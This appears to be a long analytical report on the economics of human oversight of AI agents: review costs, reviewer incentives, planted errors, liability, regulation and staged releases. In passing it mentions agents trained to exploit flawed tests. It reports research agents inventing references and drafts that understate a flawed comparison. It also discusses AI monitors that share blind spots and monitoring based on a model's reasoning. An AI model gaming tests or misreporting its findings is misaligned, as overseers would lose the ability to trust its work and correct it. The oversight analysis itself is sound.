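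Monitoring uses compute as well as people's time. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and the company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The developer gets the same ability and a better view of what the model is doing, but pays more for compute. Suppose the switch adds ten cents to the cost of each task and raises the chance of catching an error from 80% to 90%. If one task in 1,000 has an error, the switch is worth the money when an uncaught error would cost more than $1,000.

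Delay can cost far more than either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's safety requirements slow model releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. If a new model would earn $100 million a week and a review takes three weeks, the cost of the review, c, is $300 million. If the model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw and the review has an 80% chance of finding it, the review pays only if the flaw would cost the company more than $7.5 billion. This gives a developer a strong incentive to make reviews faster and some incentive to make them less thorough.

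Safety research is a separate expense from checking AI agents' work. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* reports that Anthropic devoted 6% of its research compute to safety in one week in July. That figure is conservative, because the company counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. But it covers safety work in general, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on checking its agents.

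### Paying people to stay alert

So far d has been fixed at 80%. In practice it depends on how hard the reviewer looks, and people look less hard when they expect to find nothing. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If d falls from 80% to 40%, the smallest loss worth reviewing doubles.

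A company could try to pay for more attention, but this gets harder as the AI improves. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes the model behind it.

An AI assistant gets a task wrong with probability p. A reviewer chooses an effort level, e, between 0 and 1, and corrects an error with probability q(e). The finished work is therefore right with probability

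1 − p[1 − q(e)]

The company can't observe the reviewer's effort, so it pays for results, for example a sum R for each correct output. Extra effort earns the reviewer more only when the AI has made a mistake, so the expected reward for trying a little harder is R × p × q′(e), where p is the chance of a mistake and q′(e) is the extra chance of correcting it from a little more effort. The reviewer stops adding effort when this reward only just makes up for the extra work.

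Suppose q(e) = e and effort costs the reviewer $78.125 × e². Catching 80% of errors then takes $50 worth of effort, as before. At that level, raising the catch rate by one percentage point takes about $1.25 more effort, so R × p must be $125. To get $50 worth of effort, the company must therefore pay $2,500 for each correct output if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, $12,500 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $1.25 million if it is wrong 0.01% of the time. The company pays this amount on nearly every task, because the AI's answer is nearly always right and even a reviewer who does nothing gets paid when it is.

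Yin and colleagues prove that with payments of this kind, and a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Random spot checks don't help if the reviewer's pay still depends on whether the checked answers were right. The cost also feeds back into the review rule, since c now rises as p falls:

| AI's error rate | Smallest loss worth reviewing if attention costs $50 | If the company pays per correct output |
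|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,250 | $62,000 |
| 1% | $6,250 | $1.6 million |
| 0.1% | $62,500 | $156 million |

If the AI becomes ten times better, the threshold rises tenfold in the middle column and a hundredfold in the last. A company that paid for attention this way would stop human review much sooner than it would under the simple rule, even for some very expensive mistakes.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a laboratory. Yin and colleagues also consider more complex schemes, such as bonuses for a long run of correct answers, and prove that the necessary pay still grows without limit as the error rate p falls. But the minimum they prove for these schemes grows much more slowly than 1/p. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% doubles the minimum, while 1/p rises a hundredfold. The true cost could be anywhere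 above that minimum.

The model also rules out negative payments. If the company could fine a reviewer $2,500 for each missed error, it would not need to pay $2,500 for each correct output. Few people would accept that job, and at an error rate of 0.01% the fine would have to be $1.25 million. Employers have milder penalties, such as dismissal or a bad reputation, and engineers often care whether their systems work.

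Owning shares gives an employee very little incentive to review work carefully. One who owns a ten-thousandth of the company would bear $100 of a $1 million mistake. If such mistakes occur once in 10,000 tasks, careful review saves that employee less than a cent per task.

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors. The company deliberately gives the reviewer a wrong AI answer in a small share of tasks and pays a bonus for correcting it. The reviewer's incentive then depends on the rate of planted errors, which the company controls, instead of the AI's own error rate. In the example, planting errors in 5% of tasks requires a bonus of $2,500. Reviewers would collect it on 4% of tasks, so their attention costs $100 a task however good the AI becomes. The company also loses the time reviewers spend on planted errors. These errors have to resemble real mistakes, so past errors that people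 have already corrected are a natural source.

Planted errors also measure d, and this use may matter more to an AI developer. A company that plants 200 errors and sees its engineers catch 150 knows that its reviews catch about 75% of errors of that type. Without such a test, the company can't tell a reviewer who approves everything without reading it from one who reads everything and finds it sound.

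The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists less constructive ways companies may respond to the paradox: delaying the adoption of better AI, relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had earlier derived the last response in theory, finding that an organisation that wants effort from its people may invest less in the AI's reliability. An AI developer is unlikely to make its flagship model worse for this reason, since reliability is much of what it sells. More practically, the Wharton summary suggests preferring AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know which work to check.

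### Cheap work and expensive checking

Suppose it costs $500 for a person to write a program and $50 for a colleague to check it. If an agent writes it for $5 and the colleague still checks it, the total falls from $550 to $55. If the next agent writes it for 50 cents, the total falls only to $50.50, and checking makes up 99% of the cost.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this imbalance. They model the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge push the cost of automation down exponentially. The cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether something worked. As a result, the gap widens between what agents can do and what people can afford to check.

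Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants caught on first because a person can judge an answer, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds, so buyers could check almost everything. Agents that work for days produce results that take much longer to judge. Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect companies to use agents for this work anyway, because each company gains from doing so.

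*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a set of agents that takes an economics dataset, proposes questions, runs the statistics and drafts a paper for $0.80 to $1.50 in AI provider fees. At $500 an hour, a researcher's time costs that much every six to eleven seconds. The system stops twice for a person's decision, and if the researcher spent ten minutes at each stop, their time would cost over a hundred times as much as the agents' work.

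Anthropic reports the same problem with code, where human review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more. An engineer who once spent four hours a week reviewing code would need 32 hours to review eight times as much at the same speed. Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as people's, engineers will stop writing code and only review it.

A bottleneck also changes c, the cost in the review rule. While reviewers have time to spare, a six-minute review costs $50. Once there is a queue, those six minutes come from another review, and if that review would have saved $200, the real cost is $200. More productive agents can therefore make human review more expensive even if salaries stay the same, and the company should drop reviews that would be worth doing at the old cost but not at the new one.

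People can check far more work per hour than they used to, so MIT Sloan's (2026) summary of the theory goes too far in describing the time a person needs to check AI's work as fixed by biology. A set of automatic tests might cost $10,000 to write and then check 10,000 changes at a dollar each. Programmers also stopped reading the machine code that their compilers (programs that translate human-readable code) produce, because compilers became reliable enough to trust. Catalini and colleagues' argument is more convincing for work that no test captures well, such as a choice of research direction that takes a year to prove right or wrong.

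They also argue that human oversight gradually undermines itself, because experts learn to judge work through years of routine tasks, which agents now do. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

To illustrate the incentive, suppose a junior engineer costs $200,000 a year and does routine work worth $150,000. Training that engineer costs the company a net $50,000 a year. Once an agent can do the same work for $10,000, the net cost rises to $190,000 a year. Over five years, the cost of producing an expert rises from $250,000 to $950,000, and the expert may then leave for a rival. According to MIT Sloan's summary, AI can also train experts faster. If it cut the five years to two, training would cost $380,000, still more than before.

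Senior staff are also under pressure, because writing down their judgements as training data helps to build their own replacements. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". A developer may welcome it, because it lets the developer copy scarce expertise. The risk is that the copy works well only on familiar problems, and that the people who could have handled unfamiliar ones have left.

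Catalini and colleagues warn that having AI rather than a person check AI's work can create false confidence, because systems with similar training tend to miss the same errors. Suppose one AI reviewer catches 80% of errors. A second with unrelated weaknesses would catch 80% of the rest, leaving 4% of the original errors. If the second misses exactly the same errors as the first, 20% remain, however many copies the company adds.

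When Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that the Claude reviewer it now uses on code changes would have caught about a third of them. Those bugs had got past the company's existing checks, so Claude evidently notices some things that its engineers don't. But Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in their own code, so the result does not show how often Claude would miss an error made by another copy of Claude. Catalini and colleagues worry about that case, and it is increasingly common at Anthropic.

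Even a mediocre automated reviewer is worth having if it costs little. If an agent makes errors in 5% of its changes, a reviewer that costs $1 a change and catches a third of those errors saves money whenever an error would cost more than $60. It also lowers the error rate that human reviewers face to about 3.3%, which raises the smallest loss worth a $50 human review from $1,250 to about $1,900. If the remaining errors are the subtle ones and people catch only 40% of them, that threshold rises to $3,750.

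### The oversight gap

A company can follow the review rule exactly and still have less oversight than it needs. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They distinguish both from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff and tools available. Suppose the work needs 1,000 hours of expert review a week. If the company has enough reviewers for 600 hours but they do only 400, the gap is 1,000 minus 400, or 600 hours. Hiring more reviewers would not close the gap if managers keep assigning them to other work.

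Automation could widen or narrow this gap, and most of the reasons Chan and colleagues give fit the terms of the review rule.

More capable agents may make fewer errors than people, which would lower p, or they may make more, for instance because training has rewarded them for exploiting a flawed test. Agents leave detailed records of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously in ways that employees would not tolerate, so d could rise. But d could also fall, because researchers who no longer write code or run experiments may lose the close knowledge that lets them notice when something is wrong, and agents' results may be harder to understand, perhaps because they use unfamiliar mathematics.

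If automation makes each generation of models a bigger advance over the last, each decision to train one carries more risk, which raises L. The effect on c is also mixed, because agents can free researchers from routine work and give them more time to review, while producing far more for them to review. Chan and colleagues add that researchers might spend the extra time making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

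Under the rule, a company should review less when either p or d falls. A fall in p makes oversight less necessary, so a company that cuts reviews in response may not be widening the gap. A fall in d makes each review less worthwhile, but the errors remain. A manager who sees only that reviews have stopped finding problems can't tell which has fallen, and would need a test such as planting errors to find out.

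Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and how well oversight worked in hindsight. They are particularly concerned about high-stakes use and defects rising together. Of the oversight measures, past effectiveness takes the most effort to collect and comes closest to measuring d.

They don't try to say how much oversight is enough, because people disagree about how to trade safety against speed and cost. They analyse only what would make the need for oversight rise or fall. That is reasonable, but it means a company can't look up its oversight gap as it can its spending on compute.

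### An experiment with decision gates

The most direct evidence on what people's decisions add to AI-run research comes from a much-improved version of the HLER system. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had agents use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to carry out economics studies from question to draft paper. In 100 runs, the agents worked without interruption. In another 100, a person had to approve the research question, then the plan for telling cause from coincidence, and finally publication. Three experts graded the results without knowing which version they were judging.

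The uninterrupted agents produced a critical failure in 72% of runs, compared with 16% for agents with decision gates. Invented or wrong references were the main problem in 21 of the uninterrupted runs and three of the runs with decision gates.

Some of the 56-point improvement must come from the code rather than from people, because the two versions also handled data differently. The uninterrupted agents wrote their own code to prepare the data and run the statistics, while the gated version used fixed programs for both.

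The scoring also favoured the gates. In one run, agents proposed to measure how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural people with city dwellers. A standard test showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began, so the comparison was invalid. Early drafts understated this problem. The person at the last gate refused to publish, and Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success because the system had contained the error.

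That is a fair way to score a safeguard, but the uninterrupted agents could not earn the same credit, and a person who refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero. The effect is visible in the detailed grades, where 35% of gated runs lacked a credible way of establishing cause, more than twice the 16% that counted as failures. By that measure, the gated system roughly halved the problem, from 69% of runs to 35%.

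A smaller experiment separated people from code, with 20 runs in each combination. The table gives the share of runs that failed.

| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written data code | 45% | 70% |

The failure rate was 15 percentage points lower with people when the code was fixed and 25 points lower when it was not. Fixed code made a larger difference, lowering the rate by 25 points with people and 35 without. The 15-point difference is four failures versus seven in 20 runs each, which chance could easily produce. Across fixed and unfixed code, 13 of 40 runs failed with people and 21 of 40 without, which suggests that people helped but is not conclusive.

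Zhu and colleagues see tentative signs that human gates and fixed code are complements, each making the other more valuable. But measured in percentage points, people prevented more failures when the code was unreliable, which suggests that better code partly replaced them. With so few runs, either interpretation could be wrong. If people and fixed code are substitutes, a developer that improves its automatic checks has less reason to pay for human ones.

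The experiment can't show whether the gates were worth their cost, because Zhu and colleagues did not record how long people spent at them. If the three decisions took half an hour in total and cost $250, they would pay for themselves when a flawed paper costs more than about $1,700 at the 15-point effect, or $1,000 at the 25-point effect. They would easily be worth the money if a flawed result would lead a laboratory to run a $10,000 experiment, but not if nobody would read the draft.

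Zhu and colleagues also work out in theory how a researcher should divide attention between a gate at one stage and general supervision of the project. The best share for the gate is

λ = (1/A) × ln(χnA/Z)

where n is the number of candidate results the agents produce at that stage, A and Z measure how productive attention is at the gate and in general supervision, and χ (chi) measures how closely the candidates resemble one another in quality. With χ = 1, A = 4 and Z = 8, the gate deserves no attention if there are two candidates or fewer, 40% with ten, and 98% with a hundred. This follows largely from an assumption that the burden of sorting through candidates grows in proportion to their number.

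The model predicts that gates and fixed code help most with unfamiliar data. The biggest improvement was on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. A search of medical literature for that dataset found two results, compared with thousands for each of the others. Among those others, though, the least-studied dataset improved the least, so only one unusual dataset supports the prediction.

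A human check is worth most at a decision that much of the later work depends on. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a similar system for economic theory, has nine automatic checks that can pause the work, and a person can overrule them by recording a reason. It also schedules regular human reviews. But only one modelling choice always stops the work until a person makes it. The person must decide what will count as a stable outcome in the model, because the later mathematics depends on that choice.

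Anthropic's data give some support for keeping people involved in decisions about direction. Besides testing models on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic tested them on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. In the second set, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A laboratory would therefore do better to treat a model's disagreement as a cheap signal that a decision deserves a second look, and pay a person to spend the six minutes checking it.

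## What limits the autonomy that a company can sell?

When a company uses an agent in its own laboratory, it decides whether six minutes of checking are worth the money. Once it sells the agent, each customer makes that decision based on its own costs, and courts, insurers and governments can influence that decision. A developer may therefore build an agent that works well on its own and find that most buyers still want to approve its actions.

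### What customers hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides that use into automation and augmentation. Users automate a task when they hand it over and take the result with little further input. Asking for explanations or going back and forth over a draft counts as augmentation. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business uses were automated, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat website. It counted traffic through the API, which lets a company's own software send requests to a model, as business use. For November 2025, Anthropic put the figures at about three-quarters and 45%.

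These numbers probably overstate how much autonomy businesses want. Anthropic's own example of an automated request is translating a paragraph into French, which leaves Claude almost nothing to decide. The business tasks were also shorter, and would have taken a person 1.7 hours on average, compared with 3.1 hours for tasks on Claude.ai. And the index treats each API request separately, so translating a letter counts as automated even if a clerk reads the translation before posting it.

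Anthropic reported that the automated share of its API traffic fell sharply in February 2026. Businesses may have taken back some control, but the mix of work had also changed. Claude Code, which breaks each coding job into many small requests, had grown to a large share of the traffic.

The June 2026 edition measures autonomy more directly. Anthropic (2026) rated conversations from 1 to 5 by how much the user left Claude to decide, and compared Claude Code with the company's chat products. Users gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

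The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it came from people delegating more of the same tasks. A gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations that used its mid-priced Sonnet models. So a seller can apparently get customers to delegate more by changing the product around a model. But some of the gap must come from who chooses each product, since people who use a coding agent to write a blog post probably already like delegating.

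Customers stay involved in their most valuable work. In tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, users took 1.53 times as many turns as in tasks from the worst-paid third, although Claude also wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. The review rule would predict this pattern if mistakes in well-paid work cost more.

### People plan and Claude executes

Coding gives the clearest view of how customers divide work between themselves and AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files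 to change.

A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. It took about eight actions per prompt when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Claude did more work per instruction for users with more expertise. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's apparent knowledge of the task, so an accountant who knew which rules a script must enforce could count as an expert without knowing how to program. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

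Much of that difference comes from experts doing different work. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions per prompt. That compounds to 41% more from the lowest level to the highest, compared with 140% more before the adjustment.

Anthropic could verify success, for instance because the tests passed, in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions by people rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Occupation mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, software workers reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%.

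The link between expertise and success may be partly circular, because the classifier rated both from the same transcript. It rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. A session with a visibly confused user would tend to score badly on both measures. The study also excludes unattended sessions, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of use, so the 70% figure describes only people who had already chosen to stay involved.

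Even with those doubts, the autonomy a company can sell depends partly on the buyer. The same agent can safely do more for a buyer who knows what to ask for and can recognise a wrong answer.

### Where developers refuse

How much work people will delegate to AI depends only partly on its ability. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work over the next few years. They sorted 1,535 answers from 448 people into five levels, by the most autonomy each developer would accept for a task.

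At the third level, AI may do the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it. Respondents chose that level or a lower one in 74% of answers. In another 10%, they would let AI decide and act unless the developer vetoed it, and in the remaining 16%, they would let it act with minimal human involvement and no veto.

The limits depended heavily on the task. For coding, testing and infrastructure, the median developer would let AI do the work, subject to approval. For design, planning, mentoring and communication, the median developer wanted only suggestions. One developer wrote that mentoring "shouldn't be handed off to technology". For design, the objection was more commercial, since a bad plan can derail a whole project and is expensive to reverse.

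Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers had different reasons for letting AI produce work than for no longer approving that work. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. One explained that approving a code change puts your name on it. If 60% of developers would let AI produce something, the study's estimate implies that about 55% of those who feel one standard deviation more accountable for it would.

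Accountability had no clear effect on whether developers would give up approval. They were less willing to give it up for tasks they enjoyed and identified with, and more willing for tasks they found demanding. Developers gave up approval in 26% of answers. A one-standard-deviation rise in identification lowers that share to about 21%, and the same rise in mental demand raises it to about 30%. Some developers like programming and don't want to hand it over, however good the agent gets.

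These effects are modest. The type of task and everything the survey measured about the developers explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy, and adding stable differences between individuals brought the total to 49%. Two developers with the same job and similar attitudes can still want very different levels of autonomy, so companies have a good commercial reason to let users set their own approval rules.

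The survey may also understate the demand for autonomy. Choudhuri and colleagues dropped 412 respondents whose written answers had too little content, such as "no" or "n/a", and some of those respondents may have had no objection to raise. Developers also don't usually sign the contract. A manager who wants lower costs may buy an agent that the staff would prefer to supervise closely, though the manager then has to get them to use it.

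### Why more code has brought few more releases

Coding agents may produce less additional finished software than the managers who buy them hope for. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

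| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do later in the process, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which corresponds to r = −3 in the production formula used earlier for labour and compute. If the two have equal weights and human effort stays constant, doubling the code raises finished output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

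Limits on what agents are permitted to do also explain part of the result. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* notes that the study has no estimate of how the most autonomous agents affect releases, because their makers designed them so that they cannot release software directly. The 1.3 in the table therefore comes from the two less autonomous kinds of tool. An agent with permission to publish might have produced more releases, though people would not necessarily have wanted them.

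New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them; the study does not establish which. It also does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where an agent's work can be valuable without attracting new customers.

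Businesses outside software describe similar bottlenecks. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the obstacle they raised most often was the volume of AI output that people had to check, with 49 mentions, compared with 43 for staff resistance, 42 for the need for expert review and testing, 13 for customers' scepticism and four for regulation.

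Checking AI's output was a frequent complaint, but it cancelled out the time saved in only about 5% of some 300 uses, while 55% produced more work or better work. The sample is biased in AI's favour, though, because Anthropic did not interview companies that had tried Claude and given up, as TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* points out.

One company in the study expected AI to let it hire 90% fewer claims handlers than planned. Inc. Russia reports that the company's staff, worried about their jobs, kept spending more than ten minutes on some claims that now needed only two. If a claim took 20 minutes before, two minutes of checking would cut the labour by 90%, but ten minutes would cut it by only half. Staff partly control how long the checks take, and they have little reason to work faster if the savings come from cutting their own jobs. At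 another company, managers withdrew an agent they had already installed because staff resisted it.

### Who pays when an agent is wrong

Few of those companies complained about regulation, but the law affects what they will delegate, mainly by determining who bears a loss. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after flying, which the airline's rules did not allow. When Moffatt took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

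A company that uses an AI agent to serve customers should expect to be liable for what the agent tells them. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The company's contract with the AI's developer largely determines whether it can then recover the money. Software suppliers commonly limit what they owe a business customer to roughly a year's fees. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for an agent that settles 100,000 invoices. The agent gets one in a thousand wrong, at an average cost of $2,000, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. A clerk who checked every invoice and caught every error would cost $5 an invoice, or $500,000. Letting the agent work alone saves $300,000 a year on average.

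But losses in a bad week could far exceed the average. If a faulty update made one invoice in ten wrong for a week, the company would lose about $385,000, nearly two years' expected losses, and the supplier would owe at most $60,000 of it. A cautious company might therefore keep the clerk even though the agent is cheaper on average, or look for an insurer to take the risk.

An insurer that charged one and a half times the expected loss would charge $300,000, and the agent would still be $200,000 cheaper than the clerk. At three times the expected loss, the premium would be $600,000 and the clerk would be cheaper. A higher insurance price can keep a person in the job even when the agent has not changed.

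Insurers have good reason to charge more than the average loss, because a faulty model update could hit thousands of customers in the same week. They normally rely on claims being unrelated, as fires at different customers' properties mostly are. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an agent's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

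Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Because each insurer chooses whether to use them, two companies with the same agent may have quite different cover. A company may not find out whether its policy covers the agent until it makes a claim.

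Others sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% when the policy began to 85%, the policy could pay, but it would not necessarily cover the original 5% of errors. An insurer therefore has to measure an agent's performance before it can price the policy, and a seller with good records of its agent's errors can get its customers cheaper cover.

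A seller could also carry the risk itself. It sees failures across all its customers and should know the error rate better than any of them. In the invoice example, it could charge an extra $3 an invoice, promise to cover the loss from every mistake, and expect to keep $1 after claims. The customer would save $2 compared with using the clerk. If a developer refuses to offer such a guarantee at any price, its customers have some reason to question the error rate, although the developer may only be afraid of a week of heavy claims, as the insurers are.

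The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim from the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness, and the maker can't remove that right by contract. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not a business's lost profits, so it matters far more to the maker of a medical device than to the company with the bad invoices.

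### What European law requires of the person in charge

Some laws directly require human involvement. The EU's data protection rules, in force since 2018, give people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if lenders draw heavily on it. Having a bank clerk approve whatever the score suggests may therefore not be enough to comply.

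Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

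High-risk uses include sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness and helping to run critical infrastructure. Ordinary coding agents and AI research are not on the list, so Article 14 does not require human involvement in most of an AI laboratory's work.

The article requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person doesn't have to approve every decision. Suppose a recruitment tool sorts 10,000 applications, and a recruiter who costs $60 an hour needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all costs $20,000, while checking one in twenty costs $1,000. The law doesn't set the share that must be checked. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

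The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these requirements. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. If the later date applied, a company that had built the controls for a recruitment tool by the original date would have spent the money up to sixteen months early, and a rival that waited could have undercut it.

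### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also limit autonomy before any customer gets a choice. It can separately control who may use a model, which requests the model will answer, and what the model may do without approval.

In April 2026, Anthropic applied the first of these limits to Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at hacking for general sale. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reported a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less certain practical gains in finding them. A restricted release brings in less money than a general one, but it gives defenders a head start and lets the developer see how a powerful model behaves when other people use it.

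On June 9, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). If the safeguards diverted 2% of requests, for example, the company could sell the stronger model for the other 98%. Some of the diverted requests would come from honest security engineers, who would get worse answers for the same price. Each false alarm makes the product less valuable, so a developer gains from making its safeguards more precise.

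Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

That June, an executive order had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement, but according to Lawfare's analysis, the result works like a licensing system. That seems right from a seller's point of view, because a developer that has seen the government take a rival's products off the market will treat a request as nearly mandatory.

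If sales were $100 million a week, as in the earlier example of a safety review, losing 19 days of them would cost about $270 million, less whatever customers spent on older models in the meantime. A developer that put the chance of a forced withdrawal at 10% could justify paying up to $27 million for tests or safeguards that removed the risk. Waiting the full 30 days would cost more than $400 million in delayed sales, unless the government's tests ran alongside the company's own.

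Developers can't make this calculation well without knowing what the government is testing for. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Vague rules encourage companies to be cautious and give them another reason to use a model internally before selling it.

### What a robotaxi's helpers cost

A company can also sell a product that appears autonomous and pay people to help it in the background. Robotaxis are the best-documented case. When a car from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, can't resolve a situation, such as a lane blocked in an unusual way, it can send a question to a remote human assistant. The assistant gives information or suggests a path, and the car does the driving.

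Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride.

If an assistant's time costs $40 an hour, an assumed rate that is plausible for the United States, the help costs about $1.18 a ride. Waymo's real cost is probably lower, because about half of its assistants work in the Philippines. The table varies only the number of cars each assistant covers, keeping the hourly rate and the number of rides per car fixed.

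| Cars per assistant | Cost of assistance per ride |
|---|---|
| 1 | $50.40 |
| 3 | $16.80 |
| 15 | $3.36 |
| 43 | $1.18 |
| 100 | $0.50 |

The first row exaggerates the cost of a human driver, because it assumes someone is paid to watch each car even while it is parked or charging. Even so, almost all the saving comes from the first increases in the number of cars per assistant. Going from one car per assistant to 15 saves $47 a ride, while going from 43 to 100 saves 67 cents. On 400,000 rides a week, that is about $14 million a year, so Waymo has a reason to keep improving the ratio. But once each assistant covers dozens of cars, a company gains very little by removing the last assistants, and one serious crash could cancel the saving. Waymo would bear much of that loss itself, because it sells rides rather than software.

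California also requires driverless cars to have a communication link to a remote operator, which rules out having none at all.

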